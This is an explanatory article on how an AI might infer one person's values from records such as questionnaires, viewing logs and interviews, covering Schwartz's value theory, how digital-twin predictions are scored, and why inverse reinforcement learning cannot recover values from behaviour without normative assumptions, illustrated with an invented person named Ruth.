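# What kinds of personal records can reveal a specific person's values to an AI

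## What is being inferred, and how a prediction about one person is scored

An AI system that acts for one person, whether it sorts their messages, picks what they watch or speaks for them when they cannot, needs some account of what that person values. Often it has only records, which are any stored information about the person, such as questionnaire answers, diary entries, old conversations, logs of clicks and viewing, and relatives' reports. Psychologists have long inferred values and personality from such records. More recently, researchers have given one real person's records to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and asked it to answer as that person would. Such a model is usually called a digital twin. An inferred profile is an AI's account of one person's values and preferences, drawn from records.

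Ruth, an invented person, ranks health first on a questionnaire. Her streaming log shows her watching past midnight four nights out of seven, and in her diary she regrets most of those nights. Her sister says work has always come first for Ruth. An AI deciding whether to play the next episode at midnight, or whether to move a medical check-up to fit in a meeting, will decide differently depending on which record it uses. Yet all four records could be accurate, because they may describe different things.

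### Values, and what resembles them

A value is a lasting, general aim that a person treats as important across situations, such as security or independence. The psychologist Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as "desirable, trans-situational goals, varying in importance", which serve people as guiding principles. People hold many values at once, and the order of importance distinguishes one person from another. Saying that Ruth values health doesn't distinguish her, because nearly everybody does. An AI would need to know what she gives up for her health.

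A preference is narrower than a value. It is one person's ranking of particular options. Ruth might prefer physiotherapy to surgery for a bad knee, while someone who cares just as much about health might prefer surgery because they judge the odds differently or can spare the weeks in bed. A new fact from a doctor can reverse a preference without changing the value.

A trait is a stable pattern in how a person behaves and feels. Psychologists usually measure traits on the Big Five scales of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, proneness to worry and low mood). Kimura (2023), in *Assessment of Personal Values for Data-Driven Human Resource Management*, distinguishes personality, which is what someone is like, from values, which are what they believe they should be, though some scholars use the terms interchangeably. Ruth may rarely keep a bedtime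 and still believe she should. Still, people who value self-direction tend to score high on openness. When Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action, only independence of thought accounted for this link. So even when a trait score is evidence about a value, it may be evidence about only part of it.

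A momentary desire is a passing wish, such as Ruth's wish at midnight to watch one more episode. The wish is really hers, but it is gone by breakfast. Reflective endorsement is at the other extreme. It is a person's agreement, after informed thought, that a stated value or choice is theirs. Ruth's diary seems the closest record of this, though a regret written after five hours' sleep can also be a passing mood. If she concluded, when rested and informed about sleep, that she would rather have the evenings than the extra sleep, she would be endorsing the late nights rather than the regrets.

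### Schwartz's ten values and their order

Most research on personal values uses Schwartz's theory, which names ten basic values. Schwartz derives them from three requirements that people everywhere face: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of the group. The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism, at the bottom of the table, is next to self-direction, at the top, on the circle.

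| Value | What the person is after | Broader group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
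| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint that avoids upsetting others or breaking norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Values are ordered around the circle by how compatible they are when people act on them. Achievement and power are adjacent because an hour spent getting ahead is also spent gaining influence. Achievement is opposite benevolence because that hour can't be spent helping a friend. Keeping old customs is compatible with doing what others expect but conflicts with seeking novelty. The closer two values are on the circle, the more similar their motives.

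If an attitude is linked most strongly to one value, its links to the others should weaken step by step around the circle in both directions. Schwartz gives an example from the European Social Survey of 2002–3, in which more than 35,000 people filled in a values scale and said how far they agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement fell with conformity and tradition and rose with universalism and hedonism. Evidence that a person holds one value is therefore some evidence for its neighbours and against the values opposite it. Schwartz cites support for this structure from samples in 67 nations, but it is a pattern across many people, and any one person may depart from it.

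The borders between the ten values are partly chosen for convenience. Schwartz and colleagues compare the circle to the continuum of colours, and their 2012 revision divides it into 19 narrower values, which they tested on 6,059 people in ten countries. Using the narrower values can change a conclusion. In Schwartz's questionnaires, the items about staying healthy count towards personal security. An AI that read Ruth's answer and recorded that she values security highly might expect her to see immigration as a threat, since security values predict that view. But in a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues describe, only concern for the stability of society predicted it, not concern for one's own safety.

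Ruth's records conflict less than they first seemed to once they are placed on the circle. Health belongs to security, and the late viewing looks like hedonism. "Work comes first" might be achievement, or security if she is driven by fear of losing the income, and the sister's report does not settle which. Only power lies between achievement and security on the circle, so the theory doesn't make it odd for one person to rank both highly. They compete in Ruth's week because her hours are limited. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue competing values, but in different acts, at different times and in different settings, so one late night or one skipped check-up is weak evidence of how she ranks them.

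### Predicting an act and knowing a value

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, write the measurement of values as a function:

f : (V, D) → w

V is a list of values, D is the data on what a person has done and written, and w is a set of weights for how important each value is to that person relative to the rest. Inferring a person's values means taking V and D and returning only w. Because V is an input, the result cannot include a value missing from the list. A system that predicts behaviour instead takes the data and a situation and returns an act, such as the next click or the next answer, and it can do that well without any weights for values.

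The log is probably the most useful of Ruth's four records for predicting her viewing tonight. An AI that predicted another late night would be right more often than not, but it would have learned nothing about whether she wants one. An AI with a perfect account of her values could still predict her evenings badly, because what people do also depends on habit, tiredness, money and other people. Schwartz gives the example of parents of dependent children, who avoid risky activities because they have to, however much they enjoy excitement.

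The largest study of digital twins built from interviews contains examples of both. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, revised November 2026), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and also surveyed them. They then had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the revised version, predict how each person would answer other questions. Some of its correct answers have nothing to do with values. For example, if a participant mentions being enrolled in school, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work and get credit for a correct answer.

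The interviews clearly improved predictions of people's attitudes, but not of their choices about money. Participants played five economic games with real payoffs, such as deciding how much of a sum to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.29 when it had the interview and the surveys, and by 0.27 when it had only demographic facts. Guessing the sample's average choice each time was off by 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. They did not test that explanation, but it fits the result.

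### Held-out answers, accuracy and the baseline

Nobody has an answer key to Ruth's values, but researchers can withhold some of a person's answers or choices from an AI and have it predict them. These are called held-out answers. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, gave a language model most of each person's answers, and held out their answers to 88 questions from classic decision experiments and a pricing survey.

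Accuracy is how close the predictions come to the actual answers. For answers on a numerical scale, Toubia and colleagues use this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

The absolute error is the distance between the prediction and the answer, and the range is the highest possible answer minus the lowest. If someone answers 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the model predicted 6, the error is 1, the range is 6 and the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. On a yes/no question, the accuracy is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Park and colleagues score their main survey more strictly, counting a prediction as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly. A score of 70% under one rule is therefore not comparable with 70% under the other.

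High scores are easy to get under the distance rule in particular, because on a short scale no guess can be very far off. A score therefore has to be compared with a baseline, the score a predictor reaches without personal records. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with the participants in Twin-2K-500 and compared their answers with those of their digital twins, most of which were built on GPT-4.1. The twins reached an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Nearly all of the twins' accuracy was possible without information about the individual, since the same language model reached 0.734 with none and 0.746 with 14 demographic facts per person.

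### Accuracy and correlation can disagree

The other common measure is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows roughly how well predictions rank people relative to one another. Strictly, it measures how closely the predictions rise in a straight line with the answers. Correlation can differ greatly from accuracy. For example, imagine that five people answer a question on a scale of 1 to 5, and two predictors guess their answers.

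| | Five people | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | | |
| Guess 4 for everyone | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.90 | none |
| One point too low throughout | 3, 3, 4, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Guessing 4 for everyone misses two people by one point each. The mean error is 0.4 and the range is 4, so the score is 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.90, which is high for a method that cannot tell any of the five people apart. Its correlation is undefined because the predictions never vary, and Peng and colleagues enter a zero in such cases. The other predictor puts all five people in the correct order but misses each by a full point, so it scores 0.75, not far above the 0.63 that random guesses would average on these answers. The exact-match rule favors the constant guess even more, giving it three out of five and the other predictor none.

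One of the two faults is easier to fix than the other. Adding one point to every prediction makes the low predictor perfect, but no such adjustment can make the constant guess distinguish one person from another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tested a correction of this kind on digital twins, shifting the predictions question by question. The correction removed most of the error in the averages but barely changed the correlations, as expected from the arithmetic.

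Peng and colleagues found a real case similar to the invented one when they asked people how strongly they felt a lack of control. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers was 0.105 when the twins were built from demographics alone and 0.555 when they were built from the full records, but accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. The full records helped the model rank people by how much control they felt, but its predictions stayed about as far from each person's actual answer. Across all the outcomes in the study, the average correlation was 0.197 with full records, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no information.

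Neither number alone is enough for Ruth. A correct ranking against strangers is of little use to her if the AI misjudges how strongly she holds a value, and a profile that looks accurate may only describe the average person.

A second kind of correlation is easy to confuse with the one above. A researcher can correlate one person's answers to several questions with the predictions for that person, then average the result over people. This within-person correlation is usually higher. Zhang and Ma found this for every model and task in their study of answers from the Covid pandemic. In simulations based on Park and colleagues' interviews, the correlation for the Big Five was 0.83 within people and 0.56 across people. For the economic games, the two figures were 0.48 and 0.11.

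The reason is that people tend to score high and low on the same traits. In Toubia and colleagues' sample, agreeableness averaged 4.00 on a five-point scale and neuroticism 2.71, so a model that predicts "more agreeable than neurotic" for everyone will be right about most people without using any information about them. The problem is sharper for values. A person's value priorities are a ranking within that person, so the within-person correlation is the more natural measure, but average priorities fall in much the same order in most societies. A predicted profile of Ruth has to match her answers better than the average person's profile does before its correlation with them is evidence that it captures anything specific to her.

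### Measuring against the person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answers when asked the same questions some weeks later, and it would be unreasonable to mark a model down for missing an answer that the person would not give again. Test-retest consistency measures how well a person's two sets of answers match. In Toubia and colleagues' study it was 81.72%, calculated with the same formula as accuracy.

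One way to allow for this is to divide the model's score by the retest score. Toubia and colleagues' twins reached 71.72%, which is about 88% of the retest figure and sounds close to the real person. But random guessing reached 59.17% on the same questions, and the same division turns that into 72%. A better measure starts from the baseline:

share of the gap closed = (model score − baseline) ÷ (test-retest consistency − baseline)

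For these twins that is 12.55 divided by 22.55, or 56%. Random guessing now gets zero, as it should.

The result still depends on the baseline. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes, Park and colleagues' participants matched their own answers 79.5% of the time after two weeks, and the simulations with both interviews and surveys matched them 72.8% of the time. Random guessing gets 35%, and the simulations close 85% of the gap between that and the participants' own consistency. Always picking the most common answer gets 59.3%, and the simulations close 67% of the gap from that baseline. The second figure is better for a claim about individuals, since anyone can look up the most common answer without knowing anything about the person. It also shows progress between models, since the same records closed 45% of that gap with the older GPT-4o.

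The retest figure is a benchmark rather than a strict ceiling. A person's second answer is also noisy, so a model that predicted their usual answer could in principle score higher. The figure also measures only how stable a person's answers are. Ruth could rank health first in both March and April because she thinks she ought to.

Correlations have their own adjustment for unsteady answers, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Random noise in either set of numbers drags the correlation between them towards zero. The correction divides it back out:

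corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the correlation between a measure and a repeat of itself. In Park and colleagues' data, the interview simulations' scores correlated at 0.56 with people's Big Five scores. The people's scores had a reliability of 0.86 over two weeks, and the simulations' scores had a reliability of 0.98 across two runs. The square root of 0.86 × 0.98 is about 0.92, and 0.56 divided by 0.92 is 0.61.

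The corrected number estimates how well the predictions track the steady part of people's answers. The correction doesn't make the predictions themselves more accurate, and with unreliable measures it can produce impossible values. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 1.10, though a correlation can't exceed 1. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker warns that the method is no substitute for precise measurement. He sees one good use for it, which is to distinguish a correlation that is low because of noise from one that is low because the two things are hardly related. In the economic games, people's answers had a retest correlation of only 0.44, so noise might have been hiding a good prediction. Correcting for it raises the interview simulations' correlation only from 0.11 to 0.19.

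## What must be assumed to get from behaviour to values

An AI can predict Ruth's held-out answers and still misjudge what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer what people want from what they do. It looks for the reward function behind their behaviour, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is. Ordinary reinforcement learning is given the reward function and searches for the behaviour that produces the highest total reward.

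Economists also infer preferences from choices, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and inverse reinforcement learning separately developed nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is Google Maps, where a model of travellers' route preferences, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Routes are probably an easier case for the method than Ruth's behaviour at midnight, since most drivers want to arrive soon and know roughly how.

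Behaviour has two sources in this framework. The reward function, R, is what the person wants. The planner, p, is everything that turns wants into acts, including skill, habit, false beliefs and biases. Together they produce the policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

An AI sees some of a person's behaviour (π) and has to work out their values (R) without knowing how the person turns values into behaviour (p). This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name one of them.

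### The noisy-choice rule

Most methods get round this by fixing the planner in advance. The usual choice, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality or softmax, is a person who tends to pick the better option but makes random errors, and makes fewer of them when more is at stake. For two options A and B, the rule is:

ln(chance of A ÷ chance of B) = β × (reward of A − reward of B)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the better option.

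Suppose that over two weeks Ruth is in front of the screen at midnight on 10 nights, and plays another episode on 8 of them. Her odds of playing another are 4 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 4, or 1.386. With β at 1, watching must be worth 1.386 more to her than sleep. If watching is worth 2, sleep is worth 0.614. The scale is arbitrary, since a β of 2 would halve the gap, but watching ranks above sleep at any positive β.

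The problem is that a different planner can produce the same log-odds. Suppose Ruth values sleep at 3, but its benefits arrive the next day, and at midnight she gives them just 0.205 of their full weight. Sleep then counts for about 0.614 when she chooses, and the log-odds are again 1.386.

| Reading of the log | Worth of watching | Worth of sleep | Share of sleep's worth felt at midnight | Chance of another episode | What serves Ruth |
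|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 2 | 0.614 | 1 | 80% | Playing the episode |
| Temptation | 2 | 3 | 0.205 | 80% | Stopping |

The two readings lead to opposite recommendations, and ten thousand more nights of the same log would not show which is right, since both predict that Ruth watches on 80% of nights. The recommendation depends entirely on how much Ruth discounts sleep at midnight. If she feels more than about 0.307 of sleep's worth then, the same 8 nights in 10 imply that sleep is worth less to her than watching, and the AI should play the episode.

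### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the problem is general. They suppose that the AI already knows the person's whole policy, so it can predict every act perfectly and would learn nothing from further observation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's opening theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns Ruth's actual behaviour whatever reward function it is given. That planner is compatible with her loving sleep, hating sleep or caring only about stamps. It is also absurd, so the obvious response is to prefer simpler or more natural explanations. They therefore examine which pairs of planner and reward function are simplest, and find three that nobody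 would accept.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Produces her behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and just acts this way |
| Always takes the act with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, and never errs |
| Always takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails |

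The simplicity of a planner and reward function pair is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. If a pair fits Ruth, running its planner on its reward function produces her policy. This step takes hardly any extra code, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a few short instructions, so all three are within a small constant of the simplest possible. A preference for simple explanations will therefore favour them, or at least not exclude them.

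A sensible account of Ruth would have to record when each of her biases applies and how strongly, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the account longer. They don't prove this, and a proof would need a formal definition of "sensible", which would more or less solve the original problem.

The result about opposites doesn't depend on it. If a planner and a set of rewards fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward it is given. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged. Under the noisy-choice rule, this means setting β to −1, watching to −2 and sleep to −0.614, which again gives log-odds of 1.386. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so even if the sensible account of Ruth were very simple, its exact opposite would be about as simple.

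Opposite values can sometimes be plausible explanations of the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against a very confident Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think from his manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. Calling is consistent with both explanations, even though her rewards in one are the exact negative of her rewards in the other.

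One technical way around this problem is to choose the programming language, since program length depends on it. But someone could design a language in which the right account of Ruth is the shortest only if they already knew that account.

### What follows, and what doesn't

Perfectly predicting a person's behaviour can still leave their values completely undetermined. This applies to more than viewing logs, because a policy covers everything a person would do, including what Ruth would tick on a questionnaire or write in her diary. An AI that could predict every word of the diary would still need some reason to treat the regrets she records there as reflecting her values and her viewing as a lapse.

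Armstrong and Mindermann call such a reason a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't supply. One example is that what people regret the next morning was probably a mistake. Another is that people want what they choose. A system that maximizes viewing time relies on this second assumption, whether or not its designers ever wrote it down.

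Behaviour is still useful evidence despite this result. Once the planner is fixed, behaviour reveals a great deal about the reward, and *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that knowing both the planner and the policy would be enough to deduce the preferences. In Ruth's case, fixing β and the discount on sleep determines the gap between the two options. Some accounts of her are also more believable than others. Nobody thinks she wants the reverse of everything she does, but people reject that idea using beliefs they already held about human beings.

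Researchers can make a related mistake when they study the predictive model in place of the person. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) considers models trained to predict people's choices in tasks where choices earn rewards. Deleting the reward information may hardly hurt the predictions even if people relied on the rewards, because the model can still use their earlier choices, which reflect earlier rewards. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that people barely used the rewards.

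### Modelling specific biases

One reply is to build known human weaknesses into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) starts with the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that allows only for random errors could predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. The paper's planner adds false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward delayed by d is worth 1 ÷ (1 + kd) of its immediate value, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

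In the main example, a character passes a doughnut shop on the way to a vegetarian café. Over three trips, she ends up at a doughnut shop twice and reaches the café only once, when she takes a longer route that avoids temptation. A model with only random error infers that she prefers doughnuts. The model with discounting gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

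That is some evidence that people don't simply equate the most frequent choice with the most valued one. It is weak evidence that the café is the right answer, because the margin of error of 7 points either way includes an even split. Evans and colleagues could test the model only against human judgement, and they list finding an alternative as a priority for further work.

Modelling the bias does make the two readings of Ruth testable. If the benefit of sleep comes one day later, a k of about 3.89 produces the 0.205. If she instead chooses a week ahead, both rewards are distant, and the value of watching shrinks to 0.071 and that of sleep to 0.093. The temptation reading then predicts that she will choose sleep slightly more than half the time, while the enjoyment reading still predicts 20%. If she keeps setting the television to switch off at midnight next Thursday, that is evidence against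 the enjoyment reading.

But the test only distinguishes between two planners that someone thought of. A third, in which Ruth likes to feel disciplined when it requires no sacrifice, would also fit her advance choices. Calling the discount a bias is a normative assumption, because a person could sincerely hold that tonight matters more than tomorrow.

### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

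No list of biases will be complete, so it matters how much a small error in the planner distorts the inferred values. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that inferences were far less accurate when the model treated a biased agent's errors as random than when it accounted for the bias. One of the simulated agents can see only a few steps ahead and settles for a small reward nearby. An observer who assumes that the agent saw every option will wrongly conclude that the larger reward further off can't be much better.

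Theoretical results differ on how much a small error in the assumed model of a person distorts the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for all the standard planners, even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. They advise caution in using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people prefer. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct cases in which a tiny error ruins the inference, but they consider such cases contrived. They prove that the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, under a condition that many natural biases satisfy. Roughly, the condition is that making chocolate better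 never turns someone who prefers chocolate towards vanilla.

In another test, 10 people tried to land a spacecraft in a game. They misjudged gravity and often crashed. The inferred goal became steadily more accurate as the assumed model of their planning came closer to how they really played.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. The unknown reward in the landing game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine one correct answer, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function. Small errors look manageable when the AI already knows roughly what kind of thing the person wants, but that is also a normative assumption, this time about the reward. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, by Laidlaw and Russell (2021), is encouraging in the same limited way. It covers yes/no decisions made under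 uncertainty, where the only unknown is how the person trades one kind of mistake against the other. Under stated conditions, an observer can recover that trade-off exactly even if the person decides imperfectly.

Other errors concern the situation more than the person's mind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, show that an AI that is wrong about which options someone had can, at worst, move its estimate towards the opposite of the truth. If Ruth fell asleep on the sofa and the next episode started by itself, she didn't choose to watch it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) explains that an AI can also confuse means with ends, because people choose things partly for what they lead to. Ruth's long hours may look like love of work when she is protecting her income. Most methods also assume that a person's way of choosing stays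 fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption. Ruth, for example, may still be finding out how late nights affect her.

### Speech and corrections as evidence

People also say what they want, and they object when they don't get it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the noisy-choice rule to all of these acts. To use the rule, an AI needs to know what else the person could have done and what each option would have meant for the AI's own behaviour. For example, switching a robot off is a choice between the robot stopping and the robot carrying on. The AI then treats each act as a further noisy choice and multiplies the probabilities together.

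Suppose that one afternoon Ruth can tell the AI either to stop the television at midnight or to leave it on, and she tells it to stop. On the enjoyment reading, with β at 1, she had a 20% chance of saying this. On the temptation reading, the chance is 73% if she takes the full value of sleep into account when she speaks. An AI that began with the two readings equally likely should now put about 79% on temptation, even though ten thousand nights of viewing could not have helped it choose between them.

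It could do so only because the calculation treats her afternoon words as free of the bias that affects her midnight choices. If Ruth says such things because she thinks she ought to, the sentence is much weaker evidence of her values, and the mathematics cannot determine whether that is her reason. This reply lets us choose which evidence to assume is unbiased. Trusting a calm request over a tired click seems reasonable to most people, though how far to trust it will vary because people's answers are not always stable. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

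### Agreement about what counts as a mistake

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to human observers, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which an AI could in principle use. Evans and colleagues found some of this agreement in a study of 120 people. They told participants that the character in their example knew the area, and showed them her earlier trips to the café. When she then ended up at the doughnut shop, participants rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation.

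Armstrong and Mindermann collect several limits to this agreement. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a classic puzzle about gambles, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions affects how people judge their own values. Shared assumptions will rule out the three absurd accounts of Ruth, and probably her exact opposite. They may not settle whether her late nights are a weakness or a pleasure, which is the question the AI has to act on.

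Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a more principled source for the assumptions, which is to treat apparent irrationality as a sensible use of limited time and attention. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. An AI built on this idea would give more weight to choices people made after longer thought, which favours Ruth's afternoon request over her midnight click. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the approach may avoid the impossibility result, because it considers only planners that a person with limited resources might actually use. That restriction is attractive, but it is again a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version that explains biases by the conditions in which humans evolved. They objected that it is extremely hard to carry out and assumes that human goals roughly match what evolution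 selected for.

### Whether values are a reward function at all

Everything so far assumes that Ruth has a reward function, even if it is hidden. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that such a function exists. A reward function puts every option on one scale, but a person choosing between a free country where they risk poverty and a secure one without political freedom may think neither is better without thinking they are equal. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences. Standard reward functions also add up rewards from separate moments, which makes a value like keeping a promise awkward to express. And a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, so it gives little guidance when a new option appears.

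Researchers have mostly overlooked these problems. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people decide in three stages. They evaluate the options separately under each value that applies, weigh those evaluations against one another where they can, and then act. On this account, Ruth's 8 nights in 10 may not reflect a settled exchange rate between pleasure and health. She may never have compared them, or may compare them differently on a Friday. The function that Ye and colleagues use to measure values returns one weight per value, so it would give precise weights for pleasure and health even if she had not settled how to trade one against the other.

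Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the proposal, which has more hidden parts than a planner and a reward function, and the same behaviour has to determine them all. But the proposal changes what an AI should look for. To act well for Ruth at midnight, the AI would need to know what she counts as being healthy and whether she has ever weighed that against her evenings, and her viewing log contains neither.

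## Questionnaires on values and personality

Ruth's viewing log can't show what she considers healthy, or whether she has ever weighed her health against how she spends her evenings, but someone could ask her. Everyone who fills in a questionnaire answers the same questions, so one person's answers can be compared with other people's. Using these answers as evidence of values requires its own normative assumption, which is that people's descriptions of themselves express what they value.

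### Scoring a value questionnaire

People who fill in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire read short portraits of other people and rate how well each one matches them, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One portrait, paraphrased here, describes someone who likes to come up with ideas and do things their own way, and counts towards self-direction. A portrait of someone who wants safe surroundings and avoids danger counts towards security, and one of someone who looks for every chance to have fun counts towards hedonism. The version in the European Social Survey has 21 portraits, three for universalism and two for each of the other nine values.

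A person's raw score for a value is the average of their ratings for its portraits. Raw scores are hard to compare because some people give high ratings to nearly everything. Researchers therefore subtract each person's average rating from each of that person's scores. In this invented example, Ruth and Tom rate five values on a scale of 1 to 6. Ruth's average is 4.6 and Tom's is 3.3.

| Value | Ruth, raw | Ruth, minus her average | Tom, raw | Tom, minus his average |
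|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5.5 | +0.9 | 4.0 | +0.7 |
| Benevolence | 5.0 | +0.4 | 4.0 | +0.7 |
| Achievement | 5.0 | +0.4 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| Hedonism | 4.5 | −0.1 | 4.0 | +0.7 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | −1.6 | 2.0 | −1.3 |

Ruth rated hedonism higher than Tom did, but her rating is slightly below her own average, while Tom's is well above his. An AI that read only the raw scores would wrongly conclude that hedonism is a higher priority for Ruth than for Tom.

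The subtraction also removes information about how strongly a person cares overall, so someone who cares intensely about everything can end up with the same scores as someone who cares mildly about everything. Ruth's +0.9 for security shows only how security compares with her other ratings. An AI can't work out from it how many evenings she would give up for her health.

In a personality questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they are talkative or do a thorough job. Researchers reverse the scores for negatively worded statements, then average the answers for each trait. They usually compare the result with other people's scores.

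### How far to trust one person's score

Two portraits are a small sample of what someone values. If a value's portraits correlate with one another at r on average, the reliability of a score made from k of them is:

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Two portraits that correlate at 0.35 give a reliability of 0.52, and six would give 0.76. The typical error in one person's score is the standard deviation of scores across people multiplied by √(1 − reliability). If the standard deviation is one point, the error is about 0.69 points with two portraits and 0.49 with six. Ruth's security score is only half a point above her achievement score, so a two-portrait measure can't establish which she ranks higher. Errors of this size average out when researchers compare thousands of people, but an AI acting for Ruth has only her scores.

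Asking more questions reduces random error but doesn't correct for self-image. Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues' public dataset for making digital twins, includes a 13-question social desirability scale, which measures how flatteringly people present themselves. People who scored high on it also described themselves as more agreeable (a correlation of 0.45), more conscientious (0.37) and less neurotic (−0.41). Some of them were probably embellishing. But an agreeable person may truthfully claim to be polite to everyone, so an AI that corrected for the scale would also underrate people who really are agreeable. Subtracting a person's average rating from each answer removes a habit of rating everything highly, but not a habit of rating only the admirable values highly.

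### From value scores to behaviour

In 2003 the psychologists Bardi and Schwartz compared people's value scores with how often they did things that express each value. Some behaviour ratings came from the people themselves and some from partners and peers. The link was strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and weak for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms partly hide the link. If nearly everyone helps a friend who is moving house, helping is weak evidence of who values it most. The weak link for security is a problem for an AI working for Ruth, because health belongs to that value.

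*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) describes the correlations between values and behaviour as modest and uneven. Even a correlation of 0.3 leaves much uncertainty about how one person will behave. If both scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half for the value has about a 60% chance of being in the top half for the behaviour, compared with 50% by chance.

Answers to specific questions predict behaviour better than measures of general values do. Xu and colleagues cite a 1977 review by Ajzen and Fishbein, which found that attitudes predict behaviour best when researchers measure both at the same level of detail. They also cite a 2022 study in which general moral values predicted everyday behaviour less well than values tied to the situation. So Ruth's answer to a question about how she weighs sleep against television would probably predict her bedtime better than her security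 score does, but it would be less useful when the AI has to decide about her check-up.

### Twin-2K-500

With digital twins, researchers can use a person's specific answers without choosing a formula for each decision. To collect such answers for Twin-2K-500, Toubia and colleagues recruited 2,509 Americans in January 2025 and invited them back for three more survey waves over the following weeks. The 2,058 who completed all four waves spent a total of about 2.4 hours each.

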